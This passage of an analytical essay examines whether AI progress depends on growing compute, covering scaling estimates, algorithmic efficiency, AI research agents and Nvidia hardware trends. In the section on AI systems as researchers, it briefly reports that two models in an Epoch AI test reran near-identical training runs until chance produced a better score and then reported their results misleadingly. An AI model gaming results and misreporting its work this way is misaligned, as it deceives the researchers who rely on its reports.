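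Image classification on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, had the best data, with operation counts for 62 of 166 models. Error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.11, so compute had to grow as about the ninth power of the improvement (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13.9). Halving the error therefore took more than 500 times the compute. Compute explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. A time trend, added to represent better methods, explained another 12 per cent, and three years of better methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

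Estimates based on hardware burden were steeper, with compute rising as about the 14th power of performance for ImageNet, the 7.7th for question answering, and around the 50th for the other three tasks. At the 50th power, a 5 per cent improvement takes 11 times the compute. But the figures for question answering, name recognition and translation into French rest on 13 to 16 models each, too few to support much extrapolation.

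Thompson and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect AI progress to require large amounts of computing power. Deep networks do well when they have more parameters (adjustable values) than training examples. NoisyStudent, the best image classifier at the time, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, and training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, then compute grows as n². According to statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n. Making the error k times smaller therefore takes at least k² times the examples and k⁴ times the compute, so a tenfold improvement takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

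They used a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables mattered to show why flexible models need more data and computation. A model that knew the right ten in advance needed 15 observations. One that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500 to do equally well, or 175 with a penalty for using too many variables. The penalty saved a lot of data but much less computation. On this account, deep learning beats systems designed by experts because it is flexible enough to find variables they missed, but that flexibility also makes it need a lot of computation.

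The ninth power found in practice is far above this theoretical minimum. Without better algorithms, the cost of further progress looked absurd:

| Task | Error in 2020 | Cost in 2020 | Target error | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 11.5% | $1 million | 5% | $100 billion |
| Locating objects | 46.7% | $1 million | 30% | $1,000 trillion |
| Question answering | 4.6% | $100,000 | 2% | $10 million |
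| Translation (English to French) | 54.4% | $10,000 | 30% | $1,000 trillion |

The researchers projected that reaching a 1 per cent error rate on ImageNet would cost $10²⁰, about a million times the world's yearly output. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and gave the figures to show how large the efficiency gains needed for progress would be.

The projections are imprecise even as rough indications of scale. Cutting error from 11.5 to 5 per cent is a 2.3-fold improvement, and the projected 100,000-fold rise in compute corresponds to compute growing as the fourteenth power of that improvement. The ninth power, estimated from the measure with more data, gives a rise of about 1,800-fold and a cost of roughly $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well and put the cost at $10¹⁹.

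Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues noted in a magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), that the recent trend would bring ImageNet error down to 5 per cent by 2025, if anyone could afford the computing power. Otherwise, they warned, progress could "languish". Progress on ImageNet did slow. Google's CoCa model had an error of 9.0 per cent in 2022. Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so an error near 5 per cent would be hard to measure.

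AI as a whole kept advancing. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the score was above an earlier trend for models of its type. This does not refute the warning, which was about what would happen if developers neither spent more nor improved their methods, because by then they had done both. But it does show that extrapolating the cost of a few benchmarks was a poor way to predict progress across the field.

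### How quickly methods become more efficient

The main objection to the second premise is that any given result takes less compute each year. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute successive methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

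For language models, the standard reference is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. From hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. They tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates fit the data. The study covers only pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and leaves out the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this rate with two similar ones: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

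Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute up to that time, and estimates that the compute needed for a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This estimate includes gains from post-training, and it covers only levels that someone has already reached, which are easier to match than a new level is to reach. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds about 1.6-fold a year.

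| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Language models, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 4.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 4.3 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Image classification, time trend | 2.2× | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16–60× | 0.6–0.8 |

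Part of the spread in the table's rates comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better training data. If so, estimates that hold the data fixed leave out a large part of the gain. Whether the gain comes from algorithms or data matters little for the second premise, since better data also saves compute. Even the lowest rate in the table is faster than Moore's law, which gives 1.41-fold a year.

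### Whether the gains themselves need scale

These rates treat efficiency as a multiplier that works equally well for small and large models. Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested that assumption. They started from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and swapped its parts one at a time for older equivalents. Most of the newer parts improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, improved it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous estimates from the literature for changes they had not tested brought the total to 76-fold, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period.

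Most of the missing gain appeared when the group trained models of different sizes. The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. The advantage grows because the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. If, leaving constants aside, the LSTM's error falls with compute C as C^(−a) and the Transformer's as C^(−b), with b larger than a, then the LSTM needs C^(b/a) to match a Transformer trained with C. That is C^(b/a − 1) times as much compute, a factor that grows with C. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage reaches about 350-fold.

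A second gain that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size. The gain is small for small models but about 3.7-fold at 2023 scale.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the whole period may have been about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

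The group's largest test model had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the fitted curves across about six orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in an exponent would greatly change the 350-fold figure. The group did not test changes in data or anything introduced after 2023. The basic finding is more reliable than the totals because the gap between the two designs widened within the range the group measured.

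If efficiency gains depend on scale, a shortage of compute slows AI progress both directly and by reducing the benefit of better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capabilities to the logarithm of its compute with a straight line. An innovation may move the whole line up, which helps every developer equally, or make it steeper, which helps those with large budgets most. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, rather than multiplying the effect of training compute. Even a much better algorithm would then add little until the hardware caught up.

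Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that new methods can bring larger efficiency gains at larger scale, but expects the effect to be small from one year to the next. In an invented example, a company triples its training compute and finds that its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's. At last year's scale, they are still 2.5 times as efficient. A company could measure the effect by comparing its own methods at both scales, but none has published the figures, so the size of the effect at the frontier is unknown.

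If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.1-fold, the combined gain is about 12-fold a year. If compute grew by only 41 per cent a year, a rough calculation suggests that the same gain would take about 21 months instead of one year, provided efficiency did not depend on scale. It would take about four years if all of the efficiency gains depended on growing compute. Progress would slow considerably in either case, but the difference is large enough to affect whether investors would notice.

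### Compute spent on answers

AI models use compute to answer questions as well as to train. Since 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which use far more compute per question because they work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated that this change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. A developer could thus make a large advance without a larger pre-training run, though each answer would cost more to produce.

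Thompson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that running costs are the largest part of the total for a widely used model. Longer reasoning raises these costs further, so it shifts some of the demand for compute from developing models to running them for customers, without eliminating it. The supply has also grown quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates from chip sales and performance that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. Efficiency gains also lower the cost of each answer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

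### AI systems as researchers

Almost all the efficiency gains measured so far come from human research. If AI systems could do that research, efficiency might rise faster and make up for slower growth in compute. Two tests published in October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how close AI systems are to doing so.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. It tested 20 models on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. A model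 that needed half as much computing as the baseline to reach the same score had a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, doubled only about every 15 months without accelerating, so the models had mainly become faster at reaching good results.

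A higher multiplier has the same effect as a longer run on the same chip, so good judgement can replace some experimental compute. Longer thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38 per cent and the cost rose by 53 per cent, although the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no gain.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the other test, in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The models had to invent a post-training technique as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Adjusted for the training time it added, Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and it seems to have relied on older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical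 training runs until a run scored better by chance, and both reported their results misleadingly. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better, but still fell short of the human method.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems came with a quick, reliable score, which suits a model that improves a solution step by step. When they withheld the scoring function on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the test may not have required invention. Epoch AI's test did require invention, but it consisted of a single task, and the models that had not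 seen the answer were older than Opus 5.5. In both tests, the models were bad at telling real improvements from random variation. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* similarly distinguishes between shallow and deep improvements. In one of its examples, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems helped with four recent improvements, but humans contributed the deep ones, including a new training algorithm that cut the time by 21 per cent. If most past gains in efficiency came from a couple of large changes, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then systems good at tuning and recombining known parts will speed up the kind of work that produced the smaller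 share of those gains.

Even so, that share may already be significant. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has also estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI. The estimate covers only one company and is partly a guess, but it concerns actual research rather than a test.

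Faster research would weaken the second premise but not remove it, because AI systems that do research need compute both to reason and to run experiments. They may also need large experiments to recognise the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small trial, so a laboratory short of compute could discard an innovation as important as the Transformer.

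## How AI chips kept getting faster as shrinking slowed

In 2017 Doug Burger, an engineer at Microsoft, expected AI hardware to keep improving after Moore's law ended because designers could fit chips ever more closely to the arithmetic of neural networks. He saw "decades of scaling left in AI" (Simonite, 2017, *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law*). Accelerators, the chips built for this arithmetic, later improved much faster than transistors, but several of the largest gains came from design changes that engineers can make only once.

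### Nvidia's breakdown of the gains

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the improvement in Nvidia's GPUs by cause. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers the gain from the K20X of 2012, with about 4 trillion operations per second, to the H100, with 4,000 trillion. His 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* extends the comparison to Blackwell, the 2024 generation.

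| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one package | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

The lecture gives no figure for instructions, so the factor of 13 was calculated by dividing the total gain by the other factors: 5,000 ÷ (32 × 3 × 2 × 2) ≈ 13. On a logarithmic scale, the manufacturing process accounts for only 13 per cent of the 5,000-fold gain (ln 3 ÷ ln 5,000). By this estimate, the other changes would still have multiplied performance by about 1,700 if Nvidia had stayed on the 28 nm process of 2012.

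Nvidia sells these chips, and the breakdown overstates its designers' contribution. It treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one and counts multiplications by zero that the chip never performs. It also credits the manufacturing process only with the improvement in operations per watt, although smaller transistors also made room for the new circuits. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors, while Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has 336 billion, according to AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. Each of Rubin's two main dies (single pieces of silicon) has more than 20 times as many transistors as the K20X.

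Dally's factor of 3 is reasonable if heat limits a chip, because extra transistors then help little unless each one also uses less energy. If space is the limit, his method greatly understates how much the process contributes. In the comments on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, Jacob Cannell argued that energy already limited new GPUs. The post's author replied that a chip with more transistors could run them at a slower, more efficient setting and still perform better overall. Both effects are real, so a complete halt to shrinking would probably hurt AI chips more than the table suggests.

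### Multiplying whole matrices at once

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices takes many small multiplications and additions. A processor that does these one at a time must fetch and decode an instruction for each one and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, using figures for an old 45 nm process. The arithmetic itself, one 16-bit multiplication and one addition, takes only 1.5 picojoules.

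Nvidia compensated by making each instruction do more. In about 2015 it added an instruction that performs four multiplications and four additions. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, units that multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in a single step, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total energy per operation (pJ) |
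|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 21% | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom row, close to the factor in Dally's breakdown. AMD followed with its own matrix units in 2020 and Intel in 2022, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

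This gain is nearly used up. Dally says the overhead on current GPUs is about 11 per cent, so removing all of it would let a chip do only about 12 per cent more work for the same energy.

### Fewer bits for each number

The K20X was a chip for graphics and scientific computing, which need precise numbers, so it did most of its arithmetic in 32 bits. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so Nvidia added support for 16-bit arithmetic, then 8-bit, and then 4-bit with Blackwell.

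Shorter numbers take less energy to move and to multiply. The energy needed to move data depends on the number of bits, so a 4-bit number takes an eighth as much as a 32-bit one. The saving in multiplication is larger because each bit of one number is multiplied by each bit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. In the 45 nm figures that Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, a 15-fold difference. Going from 32 bits to 4 would cut energy use by a factor of 64 if multiplication were all that used energy, but Dally counts a factor of 32.

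Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and Nvidia had to work to make so few suffice. Most of the numbers in a network lie close to zero, with a few far out. If the 16 values cover the whole range, the gaps between them are wide and nearly every number suffers a large rounding error. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces the error with two techniques:

- **Clipping.** The chip replaces the outliers with a smaller maximum value. That distorts a few numbers badly but puts more of the 16 values where most numbers lie. At the best setting, Dally says, four bits are almost as accurate as six.
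- **Scaling in small groups.** Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches the available values to fit that group. The factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 really uses 4.5.

Nvidia has halved the number of bits used to store each number three times, from 32 to four. Two more halvings would leave one bit, which can distinguish only two values. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the numbers can keep getting shorter. Dally is more hopeful, saying future chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", but he concedes that the next step will be harder than the one from 32 to 16. Another idea is to store only a number's logarithm. Multiplying then becomes adding, and with four bits the worst rounding error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the usual floating-point format. But adding becomes harder, and Dally admits that floating point is almost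 as good. Changes in number formats may double chip speed a few more times, but another factor of 32 is very unlikely.

### Skipping zeros

Many of a trained network's weights, the values it learned in training, are close to zero. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that deleting most of them did not reduce accuracy. A chip could then skip every multiplication by a deleted weight, but the remaining weights were scattered irregularly, and the circuits that tracked them used up the savings. Dally spent four or five years on designs that did not work well.

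The solution was to force the zeros into a pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero. The developer sets the smallest weights in each group to zero, then trains the network a little more so that the others compensate. The chip stores the surviving weights with a short record of their positions, picks out the matching inputs and multiplies as usual. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported this method since 2020, and it doubles their peak speed.

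The doubling doesn't help a network that doesn't fit the pattern, so Del Sozzo and colleagues report their results with and without it. Nvidia could require three of every four weights to be zero, or skip zeros in the data passing through the network as well as in the weights. Either change might bring another doubling, but with a greater risk to accuracy.

### Larger packages and faster links

A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print, connected by a link fast enough for programs to treat them as one. Dally says of this doubling that "we kind of cheated a little bit". Rubin also has two large dies, and TechSpot reports plans for a version with four. Nvidia can add more dies, but this mainly raises the number of operations per package, not the number per dollar or per joule.

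Nvidia copes with the defects in such large dies by including spare cores. The design behind the H100 has 18,432 of the GPU's basic 32-bit cores, but the products on sale use at most 16,896, so a die can have faults in 8 per cent of its cores and still be good enough for the best model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that advanced packaging and stacked memory, rather than logic dies, had limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

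Developers also have to spread large models over many GPUs. They can give each GPU a different part of the training data, a slice of every matrix or a different set of layers, and usually combine all three. The GPUs must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second to and from an H100, seven times as much as the standard connection in ordinary computers. It carries 1.8 terabytes per second for the later Blackwell GPUs and 3.6 for Rubin. Nvidia's switches also add up the results from different GPUs on the way, which halves the traffic.

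Without faster links between GPUs, most of a large system would stand idle. Dally estimates that the compute for a leading model rose about 10 million-fold between 2012 and 2024. Improvements in the GPU itself gave a 5,000-fold increase, and using many GPUs at once gave a further 2,000-fold increase, though developers had to pay for the extra GPUs. The links can probably keep improving for some time, but signals at 200 gigabits per second fade over short distances in copper cable, so Nvidia packs 72 GPUs tightly into one cabinet. It has turned to optical connections for its newest network switches.

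### What independent measurements show

Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain in twelve years amounts to a doubling every year. Researchers who hold the number of bits fixed find slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT that includes Neil Thompson, collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at 36 per cent a year, as Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

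| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year | Gain over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally | Peak speed at the fewest bits, with zeros skipped | 103% | 5,000× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit peak speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 62% | 330× |
| Rahman | 16-bit peak speed, many makers, tensor cores separate | 36% | 40× |
| Moore's law | Transistors per chip | 41% | 64× |

The two independent estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI covers more kinds of chip and tracks tensor cores separately from ordinary circuits. The MIT group puts both in one series, since they share the space on the die. The combined series is a better measure of what an AI developer could buy, but its trend includes a one-time jump, because the early chips had neither tensor cores nor 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that tensor cores were on average about 8 times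 as fast in 16 bits as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits, and about 13 times as fast in 8 bits. At the older pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, those gains would have taken seven to nine years.

Price-performance grew more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per dollar rose 41 per cent a year, the old pace of Moore's law. Epoch AI's figure is 30 per cent. Both are uncertain because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of their GPUs because they could not find a price. Even at the lower rate, AI developers kept getting more computing power for their money, at least up to 2025, so the fact that transistors had stopped getting cheaper had little effect on them.

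Rubin gives a first indication of what happens as the one-time gains run out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* repeats Nvidia's headline claim that Rubin runs models at five times Blackwell's speed and trains them at 3.5 times, both using 4-bit numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* also lists Rubin's speeds for longer numbers. The table compares these speeds with those of the B300, the improved Blackwell chip of 2025. The B300's 16-bit speed is estimated as half its 8-bit speed. The last column assumes that the B300 draws 1.1 kilowatts and Rubin draws 2.3, its highest rating.

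| Number format | B300 (thousand trillion operations per second) | Rubin | Gain | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 | 4 | 1.8× | 0.85× |
| 8-bit | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9× | 1.9× |
| 4-bit, training | 14 | 35 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| 4-bit, running models | 14 | 50 | 3.6× | 1.7× |

At 16 bits, Rubin is less than twice as fast as its predecessor and uses about twice the power. At its lower rating of 1.8 kilowatts, it would be about 9 per cent more efficient than its predecessor. The gain is small partly because Nvidia gave most of the new circuitry to shorter numbers, which its customers increasingly use. But a developer whose training run still needs 16 bits gains very little energy efficiency from the newest chip.

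All these figures are peak speeds. Epoch AI notes that AI training typically achieves 20 to 70 per cent of the peak, and better software can raise that share. Dally reports that six months of software tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on a standard set of tests.

### Memory bandwidth and the forecast of GPT-5 in 2040

A chip can multiply numbers only after they arrive from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which they arrive, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years.

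Memory bandwidth would have grown even more slowly without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of layers of DRAM stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. The stack has a much wider connection than ordinary memory, so more bits travel at once. Nvidia's first GPU with HBM, the P100 of 2016, reached 732 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 for the best data-centre GPU of the previous generation. Makers can add layers and stacks, but Constantin names cost and heat as obstacles. In 2023 the most advanced HBM cost about $120 a gigabyte, while ordinary DRAM cost $3. Heat also builds up in a tall stack, and warm DRAM loses its data faster, so the chip must refresh the data more often, which produces more heat. Constantin thought that stacking more than 12 layers might be infeasible.

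The same article, published in June 2023, contains the gloomiest calculation in this debate. Over 20 years the peak speed of arithmetic had risen 90,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth only 30-fold. Constantin reasoned as follows:

1. A large model takes six months to train, and its GPUs do arithmetic for about 60 per cent of that time. They spend the rest, about two and a half months, moving data to and from memory.
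2. More training data means more updates to the model, and each update requires reading and writing its weights. Memory traffic therefore grows along with compute.
3. Developers will not let the time spent on memory more than double.
4. Bandwidth keeps growing at its old rate, 30-fold in 20 years or about 18.5 per cent a year.
5. Compute per training run can then grow only about 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040.

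The last step leaves out the doubling that step 3 allows. Including it would raise the limits to about 6 and 35, still far below the 631-fold growth by 2030 that the trend in AI training implied. Constantin wrote that such a world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040."

The compute used in the largest training runs is a fairer test than OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, because a product's name proves little about its size. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it passes the 3-fold limit for 2030 in about eight months and the 17-fold limit for 2040 in about 21 months. Epoch AI also estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Constantin's figures imply roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so Grok 4 took some 10 to 25 times as much. Within about two years, developers had gone well past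 the limit for 2030 and approached or exceeded the one for 2040.

Step 2 was the main mistake. Constantin says in a footnote that it assumes a constant batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. Consider a layer with 10,000 × 10,000 weights. To process one example, the chip reads 100 million weights and performs 200 million operations, two per weight. To process 10,000 examples together, it needs to read each weight only once. It performs 2 trillion operations and moves about 300 million numbers, counting the inputs and outputs, which is more than 6,000 operations per number. Larger batches let compute grow much faster than memory traffic. They also let developers divide the examples among more GPUs, each with its own memory and bandwidth. Beyond a certain size, though, a larger batch improves each update very little.

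Bandwidth also grew faster than assumed in step 4. Rubin's eight stacks of HBM deliver 22 terabytes per second, 30 times as much as the P100. GPUs made that gain in ten years, while DRAM had taken twenty years to improve as much. Shorter numbers helped again, since the same bandwidth carries more of them. The P100 used 16 bits per number and Rubin uses 4.5, so Rubin can move more than 100 times as many numbers per second.

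Constantin gave the 2040 date as what would follow if memory were the limit, not as the most likely outcome. The article listed possible ways around that limit, including FlashAttention, a method that reads memory less often and had tripled the training speed of GPT-2. If such methods raised the limit tenfold or more, Constantin expected compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030, which is much closer to what has happened so far.

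The memory limit remains severe when a model writes an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the weights involved. For a single user, the chip performs about two operations per weight. At 8 bits, Rubin can perform about 800 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, a memory that delivers 22 terabytes per second allows at most 220 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

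Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that each weight the chip reads serves all of them. The chip must still read a separate record of each user's conversation, and larger groups make everyone wait longer. Dally says that Blackwell systems reach about 250 tokens per second for each user, and that Nvidia would like 2,500 to 5,000. Splitting a model across many GPUs adds bandwidth, but it also adds delays while the GPUs communicate.

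Another way around the memory limit is to keep the model's weights in SRAM on the processor itself. Nvidia's Rubin platform includes a second kind of chip, the Groq 3, with about 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth but only 500 megabytes of memory, according to Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. A 100-gigabyte model would need 200 of these chips, and that number will not fall quickly because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. The memory limit did not stop larger training runs, but it makes long chains of reasoning slow and expensive, and AI companies now rely on such reasoning for much of their progress.

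### Energy per operation

Developers who need more speed or bandwidth can add chips, but each one uses as much power as the last. Doing more computation with the same electricity supply requires less energy per operation, so energy efficiency is the hardest of these gains to replace.

Fetching a number can take far more energy than calculating with it. In the 45 nm figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the circuit, about 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from DRAM outside the chip. Newer processes have lowered all these values, but their order remains the same. Designers therefore arrange calculations to reuse each fetched number as many times as possible. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic took 47 per cent of the energy, and nearly all the rest went into moving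 data or reading and writing memory.

The energy efficiency of leading machine learning hardware has historically doubled every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Del Sozzo and colleagues find a faster rise of 55 per cent a year for the best Nvidia chip of each year at 16-bit precision. Neither rate was fast enough to keep power use level. As of 2025, the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

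Nvidia claims far larger gains. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims a millionfold improvement over six generations, including up to 50-fold from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell and up to 10-fold from Blackwell to Rubin. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites much smaller gains of 47 and 83 per cent from analysts at SemiAnalysis.

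SemiAnalysis's figures measure 8-bit operations per watt. Nvidia's measure the tokens a whole system produces per megawatt when it runs a particular model, so they also reflect number formats with fewer bits, faster links, more bandwidth and better software. AI companies benefit from all of these, but Nvidia's "up to" refers to the most favourable case, and SemiAnalysis's smaller figures are a better guide to how much the chips themselves have improved.

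The arithmetic itself could still become more efficient. Another of Nvidia's experimental accelerators, on a 5 nm process, performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second for each watt, more than four times Rubin's rate of about 22 trillion. However, the test chip measured only 0.15 square millimetres, worked on matrices half full of zeros, and ran at 0.46 volts, a low voltage that saves energy but slows circuits. A full GPU must also power its memory and links, so it could achieve only part of that gain.

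In the comments on the 2021 post, Cannell gave a 65 per cent chance that GPUs and similar conventional chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance of a hundredfold gain. Cannell later split the tenfold gain into a factor of about 2 from manufacturing and 5 from better low-precision matrix units. The post's author was more pessimistic, at least when ignoring chip design, because even the trend in transistor density would not quite produce a tenfold gain by 2028.

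*The pace of progress, 4 years later* found the forecast hard to grade because so much computing work had moved to numbers with fewer bits. It estimated 2.9-fold growth over the first four years and projected about 8-fold by 2028, but steady growth at the estimated rate would give only about 6.4-fold by the end of that year.

Rubin makes the forecast easier to judge. The leading chip in 2021, the A100, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. At its highest power rating, Rubin performs 1.7 trillion operations per joule in 16 bits, 7.6 trillion in 8 bits and 15 trillion in 4-bit training. Compared with the A100's 16-bit rate, that is 2.2 times as many operations per joule at 16 bits, almost 10 times as many at 8 bits and about 20 times as many at 4 bits.

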